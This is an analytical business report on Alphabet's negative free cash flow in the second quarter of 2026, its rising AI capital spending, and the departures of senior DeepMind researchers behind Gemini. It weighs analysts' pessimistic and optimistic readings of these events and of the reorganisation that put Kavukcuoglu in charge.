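Free cash flow is the cash a company gets from its operations minus its capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres. Alphabet's was −$5.9 billion in the quarter, down from $10.1 billion in the first quarter and $5.3 billion a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*. Tom's Hardware's *Alphabet goes cash flow negative for the first time* reports that this was the first quarter of negative free cash flow since the company listed in 2004. The table starts from net income and shows where the cash went.

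| Second quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net income | 112.2 |
| Gains on shares, almost all unrealised | −99.0 |
| Depreciation, deferred tax, share-based pay and other adjustments | +25.9 |
| Cash from operations | 39.1 |
| Capital expenditure | −44.9 |
| Free cash flow (difference due to rounding) | −5.9 |

Alphabet's capital expenditure was more than twice its level a year earlier, but this spending reduces profit only gradually. Alphabet pays for a server within months and deducts the cost from profit as depreciation over the years the server is in use. In the first half of 2026 it spent $80.6 billion on such assets and recorded $13.6 billion of depreciation. It also had $122.8 billion of assets, mostly unfinished data centres and equipment, that were not yet in use and so not yet being depreciated. Depreciation on those assets will reduce profits later, whether or not demand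 holds up.

The TPU business also used cash, because Google has to build systems before it can sell them. Alphabet's inventory, which includes those systems, rose from $2.4 billion at the end of December to $10.0 billion at the end of June.

Alphabet was in no danger of running out of money. Its free cash flow over the 12 months to June was still $53.3 billion, and it held $242.5 billion in cash and securities. About a third of those holdings were SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell.

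### Why the shares fell on July 22

Alphabet published the results after the stock market closed, and its shares fell more than 3% in after-hours trading, when fewer people trade and prices can move more easily. S&P Global attributes the decline to the negative cash flow and higher spending plans. Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* also cites spending, but only as the likely cause.

Alphabet had raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global. After the $80.6 billion spent in the first half, the new range implied spending of $57–62 billion in each of the two remaining quarters. If cash from operations stayed at $39.1 billion a quarter, free cash flow would be between −$18 billion and −$23 billion a quarter. The second quarter was therefore unlikely to be an exception, and Ashkenazi told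 shareholders that free cash flow would remain under pressure.

The 2026 plan rose by only $15 billion, while a 3% fall in the value of a company worth more than $4 trillion is over $120 billion. Investors were probably thinking about later years too. Ashkenazi said that capital expenditure would rise significantly again in 2027, and Alphabet's commitments to suppliers and other contractual obligations had reached $811 billion. That is far more than Cloud's $514 billion backlog, although Search and Google's own research will use some of what Alphabet is buying.

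Shareholders were already bearing the cost of the expansion in other ways. Alphabet bought back $28.3 billion of its shares in the first half of 2025, which returned cash to investors and left each remaining share with a larger part of the company. It bought back none in the first half of 2026, and in June it raised $49.6 billion by selling new ordinary and preferred shares.

Ashkenazi gave a more favourable explanation for the spending, saying that Alphabet had raised its plan mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner and that demand still exceeded supply. Google was so short of computing power that it planned to rent some from other companies, which would slightly reduce Cloud's margin in the third quarter. Pichai argued that a few expensive months were worth it to keep customers whose contracts would run for years. Morningstar, which also thought investors should pay more attention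 to the returns on AI spending, kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at $433. One quarter's results could not resolve the disagreement about how long demand would last.

### What analysts asked

Nine analysts questioned Alphabet's executives on the call, and three asked directly about competition in AI models. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how confident Pichai was that Gemini could stay at the frontier and how Google would catch up in coding. Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could release models faster and whether the market for its cheaper Flash models was too crowded. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked what advantage Google would have if every company's models became equally capable.

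Pichai answered Nathanson by pointing to the complete products Google builds around its models and said Cloud would also offer other companies' models. He told Sandler that Google planned to release models almost monthly.

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley and Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked about the returns on AI investment, and Pichai said he had become more optimistic over the past year. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the backlog consisted of TPUs, but Ashkenazi gave no figure. Sheridan also asked how Google divided the chips between customers and its own teams, and Pichai replied that frontier research came first.

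Pichai's reply to Anmuth mattered most for what happened two weeks later. He acknowledged that Google needed to improve in coding and said that competing at the next frontier would take a much larger model, Gemini 4, which Google had only begun to train. Investors therefore knew before August 5 that Google's position in AI models depended on an unfinished project, but not that Dean and Vinyals would leave before it was finished.

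## The view that Google is losing the ability to build leading models

Some people took the news of August 5 as a sign that Google could no longer build the best AI models. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, was among the milder pessimists, since he forecast a delay and left room for a recovery. In comments Cai quoted that day, he said Google had a deep bench of talent, but that losing Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le would "leave a mark for some time". He also expected Google to have trouble getting "innovation and execution back online".

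On August 7, Kan and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of regaining the lead had "dropped to zero". They expected Google to keep releasing models, but not ones that would be among the best.

SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, and the article repeatedly refers readers to its paid products. Bold forecasts attract subscribers, which is a reason to be wary of a number as absolute as zero. But the firm had told paying clients much the same a few months before the news, and on July 9 it predicted that the AI laboratories of Meta and SpaceX would probably overtake Google by the end of the year. Both were ahead within about a month, at least on the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose chief executive, Micah Hill-Smith, described the ranking to Nolan.

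Kan and colleagues mainly blame Google's culture, which they call bureaucratic, slow and timid. They write that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google would not release it for fear of disrupting its main business. They also think Google's decision to sell so many chips to Gemini's competitors shows a lack of conviction. A news report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes supports the charge of bureaucracy. In it, two former employees said that competing factions had slowed efforts by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and others to move faster in AI coding. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were all building their own coding tools.

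Kan and colleagues treat the departures as mostly a symptom of Google's culture, and say the trouble was never Dean or Shazeer. But that culture was presumably no better in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which they call arguably the world's best model at the time. A slow company can evidently still build a leading model, so the culture argument supports low odds of Google doing so better than it supports zero odds. Zero did prove too low, since a Google model called Carbon topped one AI index by late October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

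Shareholders do not seem to have gone as far as SemiAnalysis either. If a leading model were worth $1 trillion to Alphabet, cutting the odds of having one from 50% to zero would have cost shareholders $500 billion, far more than they lost on August 5. Investors may have been less pessimistic than SemiAnalysis, valued a leading model at less, or already thought the odds were poor.

### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

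People who held this view had some reason for it. Google releases Gemini in several sizes, including Pro, which is large and the most capable, and Flash, which is smaller, faster and cheaper. At the company's developer conference in May, Pichai said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three missed deadlines in total. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* points out that Google's newest Pro model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February.

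The main difficulty was coding. Bloomberg reported on July 16 that Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding skills, with disappointing results. The model was months behind schedule, according to Reuters' summary of the same report. The June deadline had passed only about two weeks earlier, so Bloomberg was presumably measuring the delay against an earlier internal plan. Alphabet's shares dropped nearly 3% after the report, according to Outlook Business, so investors had already reacted to the delay three weeks before Dean left.

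The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google had discarded candidates for the Pro model because they did not improve enough on Flash (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). This is more worrying than a missed date because a Pro model needs more computing power than a Flash model, and if it is barely better, Google is getting little for the extra cost. Flash's rapid improvement may partly explain the narrow gap. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, scored more than 10 points higher than its predecessor on a coding test while using fewer tokens (Sophia and Cai, *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*).

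Kan and colleagues also claim that Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro, but give no source. A Google spokesperson told Nolan, for an article published three days later, that the model was in testing. Shao notes that Google's website still listed it as "coming soon" on September 3. These statements do not disprove the claim, because Google may have kept testing a model that it no longer expected to release. The public evidence shows that the model was very late, but not that Google had cancelled it.

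Google had no new Pro model, so its small models were competing against its rivals' large ones. Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth in early August, "depending on how you count", and Shao put Google's best model tenth on the Artificial Analysis index a month later. These rankings fairly reflect what customers could buy from Google, but they are a less reliable guide to what DeepMind could build. Still, a laboratory with a much better model ready would have had strong reasons to release it.

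Nolan spoke to three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee about what had gone wrong. All three engineers said the delays happened because the company had failed to prioritise coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. The same engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people burn out when every week is crunch time. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) draws on interviews with half a dozen current and former employees, one of whom gave a very similar account of how Google neglected coding.

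The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters. But Pichai had publicly conceded that Google needed to improve in coding, so that weakness is hardly in dispute. The effect of exhaustion is much less certain. Google denies that low morale held back its models, and neither outlet could compare DeepMind's working hours with those at Anthropic or OpenAI, where people also work under great pressure.

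### Slower growth in use

Kan and colleagues saw slower growth in outside developers' use of Gemini as another sign of decline. That use went from 10 to 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute in the first half of 2026.

The slowdown looks less serious when the previous quarter is included. Alphabet said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that the 10 billion was up from 7 billion, a 43% increase. The 60% growth in early 2026 may have been the exception, and the 38% that followed is close to the earlier rate. These percentages come from rounded figures, so a difference of a few points means little. At 38% a quarter, usage would more than triple in a year. Growth in the following quarter was about 40%, according to Rijo.

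Comparisons with other companies' models are more useful to the pessimists, because the whole market was growing fast. Axios reported that in July no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Developers can easily switch models there, so their choices are some evidence of which ones they prefer. But OpenRouter does not count customers who go to Google directly, as large businesses often do.

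### Who left

Prominent researchers had been leaving for some time before August 5.

| When they left | Who | Main work at Google | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2026 | David Silver | Reinforcement learning, AlphaGo | Ineffable Intelligence, his own startup |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer | Co-led Gemini | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | John Jumper | AlphaFold | Anthropic |
| Summer 2026 | Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold | Anthropic |
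| August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals | Co-led Gemini | Discovery Loop |
| August 2026 | Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le | Infrastructure; AI research | Discovery Loop |

Fortune (2026) wrote in June that DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left. Of those who have left, Jumper, Adler and Pritzel were best known for predicting protein structures, so their departures are clearer evidence of trouble in DeepMind's science than in its Gemini language models.

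The loss of Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals is the best argument for pessimism on the list, regardless of how many people left in total. They were three of Gemini's four leaders during Google's recovery from the shock of ChatGPT, which took about three years and ended with Gemini 3. Google was behind again and had to catch up without them.

Departures of less famous researchers may matter just as much. Kan and colleagues say they first lost confidence in DeepMind partly because so many people were leaving its reinforcement-learning teams. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, and AI companies rely on it heavily to teach models to write software. Kan and colleagues do not say how many people left, but they give the example of an engineer known as Tibo, who left for OpenAI in July 2024, co-led its first coding-agent team and now runs Codex, its coding product.

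### Zeki's staffing data

Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical talent, has tried to count such moves. It used public information, compiled in August 2026, to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported the results on August 27 in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki excluded managers and executives, so its data mostly describe researchers and engineers below Dean's level. It may also have missed staff without public profiles.

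| Company | Period | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

The figures for the other three companies are for 2025, and DeepMind's latest figure is for a quarter that had not ended when Zeki compiled the data. The other companies' ratios may also have changed by the summer of 2026, so the table cannot show how far behind them DeepMind was then.

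The starting ratio of 12 may also be inflated, because Google merged its Brain laboratory into DeepMind in April 2023, at the beginning of the quarter it covers. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals, the ratio would greatly exaggerate how well DeepMind was recruiting. Nolan does not report how Zeki treated the merger.

The ratio can also fall because a laboratory hires fewer people, even if departures stay the same. A laboratory that hires 600 people while 50 leave has a ratio of 12. If it cuts its hiring to 100 and another 50 leave, the ratio falls to 2. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, against 27% at DeepMind. If OpenAI began a year with 100 of these staff and grew at its average rate, with 5.7 hires per departure, it would hire about 118 people and lose 21. A laboratory of the same size that also lost 21 people but grew by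 27% would hire 48, a ratio of 2.3. Most of the gap between the two laboratories' ratios could therefore come from OpenAI's faster growth.

Anthropic's advantage is harder to explain away. It has grown by about 152% a year, so by the same method it would lose only about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start. DeepMind was also losing many of its researchers to the companies it most needed to catch. Anthropic was the most common destination, taking 25% of the people who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, followed by Meta with 21% and OpenAI with 14%.

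Zeki also reports a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2% of the people who left specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. These are shares of two groups of different sizes. If 100 people left and 200 joined, DeepMind would have lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31. It would lose specialists overall only if it hired fewer than about 1.2 people per departure. The newcomers may well be less experienced, but these percentages don't show that DeepMind was running short of people who work on language models.

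### Did people leave because Gemini was failing?

Investors need to know why people left before they can use the departures to predict Gemini's future. If people left because Gemini was already in trouble, the departures revealed a problem that shareholders may have underestimated. If Gemini was basically sound, the departures matter only as far as they make the next model worse.

Dean and Vinyals left in August, so their departure cannot have caused Google to miss a launch in June. The coding problem was, by the engineer's account, almost a year old when Shazeer announced his move in mid-June, so his departure does not explain it either. Earlier departures from the reinforcement-learning teams could have contributed to the delay, because those teams work on the skills that Gemini lacked.

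Employees told Nolan that frustration at Gemini being behind was one reason for the exits, but they also mentioned large cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some staff resigned over Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's position had worsened as it tightened its rules on publishing research, including a six-month embargo on some papers. Any of these other reasons could make a researcher leave a laboratory with an excellent model.

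One departure can also lead to others. Adler and Pritzel followed Jumper to Anthropic, and Hurd said that researchers who start companies often bring friends. A group of exits may therefore reflect one person's decision more than several independent judgements about Gemini. Investors who treated the departures of Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le as four separate judgements against it were probably counting too many.

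Losing many engineers to a rival did not stop DeepMind from building a leading model in 2025. In June of that year, Fortune (2025) reported a finding by the venture-capital firm SignalFire that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to move the other way. Google released Gemini 3 five months later.

But a model takes many months to develop, and Gemini 3 may have benefited from work that those engineers did before they left. In that case, their absence would have hurt later models, and Google did fall behind in 2026. The SignalFire figures are as consistent with that explanation as with the idea that the losses did little harm. The August departures came after Google had fallen behind, so they are better evidence that it was already in trouble than of what caused the trouble. No published data measures how much those departures would weaken Gemini 4.

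### Google's reply

Google disputes that it is short of talent. In July it told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accepted. Google's figures and Zeki's falling ratio could both be right, because slower hiring would lower the ratio even if departures did not rise. Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on Zeki's findings.

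Both of Google's figures are limited because they cover the company's AI staff in general and date from before Dean's group left. The attrition rate counts the departure of a new graduate the same as that of a co-leader of Gemini. The acceptance rate leaves out people who never applied because they preferred Anthropic. According to one of Nolan's engineers, Google was also worried enough to pay some DeepMind staff large retention bonuses.

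After the reorganisation, Pichai told employees that Google still had "amazing talent", and a spokesperson told Nolan that people regularly move between technology companies. DeepMind was still hiring about two researchers or engineers for each one it lost. eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026) argued in June that the departures had damaged confidence in Google's plans more than they had measurably slowed Gemini, but its evidence was weak because it relied on usage figures from 2024 and early 2025.

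New recruits can replace much of what a large laboratory loses, but few people have led the training of a frontier model. Google still had one of them, Kavukcuoglu, as well as the many engineers who had built Gemini 3 under its former leaders and stayed.

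## The view that investors overreacted and the new leadership would help

Other people who follow Alphabet thought the sell-off was excessive. Barton Crockett, an analyst at the brokerage Rosenblatt, called it "a bit of a nervous reaction" and said that frontier models were only part of the story, according to Kavout's *Alphabet's 4% Drop Masks AI Momentum Amidst Strategic Leadership Shift*.

Crockett was in effect arguing that V, the extra value of a leading model to Alphabet, is small, and so four departures and a change of manager could hardly justify the fall. But investors also seem to have regarded models as only part of the business, since Alphabet kept about 96% of its value. To show that they overreacted, Crockett would need to show that the part at risk was worth much less than $187 billion, or that the departures barely threatened it.

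Some optimists went further and expected the reorganisation to make Gemini better.

### Analysts' price targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year. The table shows nine firms' targets before and after the July results, taken from Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Alphabet (GOOGL) post-earnings* and the trading platform Webull. All nine firms rate the shares a buy or the equivalent.

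| Firm | Rating | Target before July results | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal Research | Buy | $470 | $475 |
| RBC Capital | Buy | $475 | $475 |
| Citi | Buy | $447 | $447 |
| Wedbush | Outperform | $445 | $445 |
| Roth Capital | Buy | $435 | $440 |
| Barclays | Overweight | $405 | $425 |
| Wells Fargo | Overweight | $418 | $411 |
| Oppenheimer | Outperform | $445 | $400 |
| Morgan Stanley | Overweight | $415 | $400 |

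Wall Street's average price target for Alphabet was $428 just after the reorganisation, according to Raghunath. *Alphabet Is Down 15% From Its High as AI Leaders Exit* (Asuncion, 2026) reports that the average was still about $428 on August 17 and that no analyst had a sell rating. An analyst who thought Alphabet had lost $15 a share in value should have cut the target by roughly that much, so the unchanged average fits Crockett's view.

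It is weak support, though, because analysts had just revised their targets for the July results, and many wait for the next results before changing them again. A few could also have cut their targets without moving the average much. The average was already 14% above the share price on August 4, so analysts thought the shares were too cheap before anyone left.

Not all the optimists shared Crockett's reasoning. Citi's analysts expected Google to launch Gemini 4 in the fourth quarter and to release models faster after that. Their $447 target therefore depended on some success with frontier models, and a long delay to Gemini 4 would undermine it.

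Morningstar's *Alphabet*, a note on the earlier exits of Shazeer and Jumper, kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at $433 and called the sell-off a buying opportunity. The shares rose from about $350 in late June to $377 on August 4, but fell to $345.90 by August 14, erasing the gain.

Asuncion, who writes for a company that sells stock-analysis software, argued that the shares were cheap. They traded at 17 times the past year's earnings per share, a lower multiple than that of any other very large technology company. But those earnings include the second-quarter gains on Alphabet's stakes in other companies. A multiple of 17 implies earnings of about $20.35 a share, and the gains contributed about $6.35 of that. Without them, the multiple is about 25. Analysts' 2027 forecast of $14.74 a share, as reported by Webull, gives a similar multiple of 23.

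Asuncion's own comparison with Meta also weakens the claim. On a measure of profit that normally leaves out investment gains, Alphabet was valued at about 16 times expected profit and Meta at about 10.

Investors grew more nervous in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after the next quarterly results, their worst one-day drop on record, according to Bloomberg's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026). Because the fall followed new financial information, it doesn't establish whether the August price was too low, but it is evidence against the view that investors were only briefly alarmed by the departure of well-known people.

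### Why Google Cloud welcomed the change

A source with direct knowledge told Cai that senior leaders in Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, had cheered Kavukcuoglu's takeover on August 5. Kavukcuoglu had worked more closely with them than Hassabis had, and the source expected him to steer Gemini towards products.

Some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters he often put science ahead of making money for Google. Three said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. Insiders also said he had worked against projects that might have brought in new revenue or strengthened Google's position in AI. His allies inside Google denied that he was too focused on long-term science or neglected the business.

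Cloud's leaders had an interest in the change because they competed with DeepMind for chips and stood to gain from a laboratory run with their customers in mind. But people in other parts of the company also complained about Hassabis's focus. A Google executive told Albergotti that Hassabis had not been focused on the work that mattered most to Google's standing in the AI race, and that the change would speed it up. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Brin was deeply involved. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and worked across both time zones.

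It is harder to show that his priorities slowed Gemini, because Albergotti's two sources said he had been passing its daily management to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. Gemini 3 succeeded in that period, but the missed deadlines of 2026 also fell within it, and Kavukcuoglu shares responsibility for them if he deserves credit for the success. The optimists therefore need to explain what Kavukcuoglu could do after August 5 that he could not do before.

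### One line of command, mostly in California

Part of the answer is that Kavukcuoglu had one fewer boss. When Pichai made him chief AI architect in June 2025, he began reporting directly to Pichai but remained DeepMind's chief technology officer, a job in which he still reported to Hassabis, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

A manager with two bosses may need both to agree on which skills to train first, how many researchers to assign or when a model is ready. If Kavukcuoglu had wanted to move people and chips from a long-term research project to coding, Hassabis could have objected as head of the laboratory, and Pichai might have had to decide between them. After August 5, Kavukcuoglu could make that choice himself and answer to Pichai for the result. He also ran the teams for the Gemini app and outside developers, so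 users' complaints could reach the people training the model more directly.

Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, made the most confident case for this change in the firm's *Google’s AI Strategy is in its own ‘Discovery Loop’* (2026). He called the reorganisation the right diagnosis and the right fix. He argued that good research should lead to a good Gemini, which should bring customers to Google Cloud, but that DeepMind had pursued scientific milestones without enough urgency about products. He said Anthropic and OpenAI had built their research around commercial goals from the start.

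Shah also described Google's gap as commercial rather than technical, which is hard to reconcile with its poor results in coding, where Albergotti put it about six months behind the leading models. Better sales teams would not close the coding gap, though a manager who listened to customers might have seen sooner how much coding mattered to them.

The move to California was also meant to speed up decisions. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that researchers from Brain and DeepMind kept working on separate continents after the 2023 merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. London is usually eight hours ahead of California, so its working day ends roughly when California's begins. A question an engineer in Mountain View asks after lunch may have to wait until the next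 day.

By August, Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, the head of an important AI coding effort, had moved to Mountain View, where Brin was also based. The three could now settle many questions about Gemini in person. In June, Brin had said that he poked and prodded the team, sometimes disruptively, while Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View and that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London. But Bloomberg reported that many of the people running Gemini were now together in California, and their location matters more to this argument than the number of leaders in each city.

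The same change could also lead more researchers to leave Google, which would reduce the benefit of faster decisions. One engineer told Nolan that many colleagues were upset about losing Hassabis as chief executive and some of DeepMind's separateness from Alphabet. Simon Bouton, who oversaw the laboratory's operational staff and had been there for 13 years, was planning to leave for a London startup, according to Bloomberg's source.

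### What Google kept through Discovery Loop

Optimists also pointed out that Dean's group had not joined a competitor. Asuncion called Discovery Loop a "funded, friendly spin-out" because of Alphabet's investment and cloud contract. Shah thought the four founders were not entirely leaving the Google family.

This argument has some merit. Alphabet would share in any profit from Dean's work, whereas Shazeer's now benefits OpenAI. Alphabet's private holdings also show that a minority stake can become extremely valuable. But if Alphabet owned 10% of Discovery Loop, the startup would have to be worth almost $1.9 trillion for the stake to match the $187 billion that Alphabet's shareholders lost on August 5. Dean's warning that the founders might not always put profit first makes such a return a little less likely.

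The cloud contract is small by Google's standards. Even if Discovery Loop spent its entire $1.2 billion seed round on Google's computing power, that would be less than 5% of Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue. Some of that money would also have come from Alphabet's own investment in the company.

Neither arrangement brings back Gemini's former leaders. Asuncion wrote that the team running Gemini had stayed intact, but Dean and Vinyals were two of its co-leads, and The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* points out that they left on the day Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the next model. Similarly, Alphabet earns money from its stake in Anthropic and from selling it computing power, but Anthropic's progress in coding has not made Gemini any better at it.

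The joint research that Pichai and Hassabis announced comes closest to replacing some of the founders' work, because it includes infrastructure, the field Dean and Ghemawat are known for. It might help Google train models more efficiently, but it does not require anyone at Discovery Loop to work on Gemini.

Entrepreneur's *Four top Google scientists are leaving to start their own AI company* reports that Pichai tried to persuade the group to stay before giving the move his blessing, so he evidently did not regard the stake as an equal exchange. Once they had decided to go, investing was sensible because it made Google's loss somewhat smaller, but that does not mean Google lost little.

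### Slow approvals and earlier reorganisations

The case for the new leadership is weakest if Google's procedures, rather than the people it replaced, were holding Gemini back. In July, ten current and former employees told Bloomberg that many layers of stakeholders took part in preparing a model for release, because Google wanted to use it in Search, Maps, YouTube and other products. One former employee compared getting every department to move in the same direction to boiling an ocean. Siegler quotes the report at length in *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* and concludes that bureaucracy had replaced timidity as Google's main problem.

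Changing the head of DeepMind does not remove those layers. Google Cloud and the Android team were building their own coding tools, and Kavukcuoglu did not gain control of either team. Only Pichai could make all three groups work on one product, and he could have done that before August.

People who left also complained more about the company than about Hassabis. Tim Rocktäschel, who quit Google to help found Recursive Superintelligence, said the startup had "much less bureaucracy and politics", in remarks published by SynBioBeta.

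Google had tried reorganising before. In April 2023, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that combining Brain and DeepMind would significantly speed up progress. A year later, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced changes to simplify decisions and help people work faster. That October, in *The AI opportunity* (Pichai, 2024), he announced that more teams would be reorganised to keep increasing the pace. Kavukcuoglu's promotion in 2025 was supposed to bring faster iteration. One of the engineers Nolan cited said that Google usually responds to poor performance with a huge reorganisation.

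The optimists' best reply is that an earlier reorganisation worked. Siegler, who spent 11 years at Google's venture fund, credits the 2023 merger under a single leader with ending Google's first period of falling behind. Siegler's later article, *Google's Mind Is Now Less Deep*, argues that Google has too many people in charge and that running DeepMind less independently could help Kavukcuoglu unite them, but only if Kavukcuoglu has the authority to do it.

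Gemini 3 came out about two and a half years after the merger, so even a successful reorganisation may not help quickly. The 2026 changes were smaller than combining two laboratories and could take effect sooner, but Google was already training Gemini 4 when they began. Kavukcuoglu could still influence the model's later training and release, but Google had made many of the early choices before he gained his new authority.

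Google's smaller models complicate the argument about bureaucracy. Shao reported in early September that Google had released four Flash models in 106 days, so its approval process could move quickly when a model was ready. Most of that period came before the reorganisation, so the reorganisation cannot explain that pace. The Pro model was late at least partly because the candidates were not good enough, and a shorter chain of command would help with that only if it led to better choices about what to train.

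Shah suggested watching for more senior departures over the following two quarters, which he would take as confirming a deeper cultural problem. He also said Pichai had nobody left to blame for the next failure because he had taken direct control of AI.

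## CNBC's question: does Google need to build the best model itself?

Much of the argument about Kavukcuoglu assumed that Google should have a leading model. By August 7, CNBC had questioned this assumption in an article headlined "Google is expanding its AI empire — and losing the people who built it". Below the headline, CNBC wrote that the cloud boom was "testing the company's commitment to frontier AI", a line that WorldPing's *Google is expanding its AI empire* reprints. Google Cloud could earn a lot by supplying chips to other AI laboratories, and CNBC asked whether Google would still pay to compete with them.

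### Chips for customers, chips for researchers

The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* and Income Magazine's Romanian article *Google îşi extinde imperiul AI, dar pierde cercetătorii care l-au construit* both summarise CNBC's reporting. Unnamed sources told CNBC that some Google researchers could not get enough computing power for their projects, while Google Cloud supplied TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic. Income Magazine also lists bureaucracy and the slow path from research to products as reasons specialists preferred OpenAI, Anthropic or a small startup.

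On this account, the 82% growth in cloud revenue and the departures were connected, because chips that went to customers were not available for research, and researchers left in frustration. The Next Web makes this connection most firmly.

The frustration is probably real, because named people described it to Bloomberg in May. Julia Love's report, which Advisor Perspectives republished, describes how Andrew Dai, then a DeepMind researcher, showed Gemini photographs of a board game in 2025 and asked who was winning. Gemini could not tell. Dai wanted to work on the problem but concluded that he would never get enough chips for it at Google, so he left to found Elorian, a visual reasoning startup.

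But the shortage began before the cloud boom. Dai said that Google paused some research projects for about a quarter in 2024 because it needed the chips for a large training run of its own, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

The number of chips did not always matter most, either. Google offered Anna Goldie more computing power to persuade her not to launch a startup, but she left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence. She told Love that she had since found about as much computing power outside Google and no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

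Dean's case fits CNBC's explanation less well than Dai's, since Dean has not publicly blamed a lack of chips. His startup now gets its computing power from Google Cloud, and as a customer it may have a firmer claim to that power than researchers inside Google do. Dai said that those researchers could not always count on the chips they had been promised, whereas a startup that pays for a year's supply will get it.

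Neither summary of CNBC's article gives the share of TPUs that goes to research, the change in that share as Cloud grew, or the number of people who left because they lacked chips. Zeki's data, which Fortune (2026) published later in August, measure DeepMind's turnover but not the reasons for it. The link between cloud sales and the departures is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

The Next Web also wrongly counts the last of the eight people who wrote Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, among Dean's group. None of Discovery Loop's four founders wrote that paper. The last of the eight to leave Google was Shazeer. On June 22, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) covered his move to OpenAI. Income Magazine, working from the same CNBC article as The Next Web, names Shazeer and correctly reports that all eight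 have left, so the error is probably The Next Web's own.

### Whether Google would settle for second place

The Week's *Google* summarises a separate CNBC piece in which Arjun Kharpal approached the subject through investors' scrutiny of Alphabet's spending. He thought Google still supported DeepMind's science, but that the new leadership pointed to more emphasis on making money from AI and less on long-term projects.

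This claim is narrower than the one in CNBC's other article. Kharpal could be right even if Google was trying harder than before to build a leading model, because a company can cut back on speculative science to put more into its main model. Kavukcuoglu had told staff on August 5 that the plan for Gemini was his main concern.

Nilay Patel and Hayden Field discussed the larger question a week after the reorganisation, in The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* Patel imagined a Google that stays one or two steps behind the frontier. It would run cheap Gemini models in Search and Gmail and sell computing power to companies chasing AGI.

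Field did not expect Google to choose that course soon, because investors like to hear that the company is at the frontier. She thought it might do so in a year or two if it kept losing people and falling behind. She also described a middle course, in which Google focuses on products and sometimes catches up with the best models, but only by following other labs' ideas.

Shareholders' behaviour gives Field some support. They sold Alphabet shares both when the company lost two of Gemini's leaders and when it raised its spending plans. They seem to have wanted Google to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic while spending less, which is hard to do.

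### How Google divides its TPUs

Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, told Love that "every TPU has three suitors": paying customers, Google's own products and researchers.

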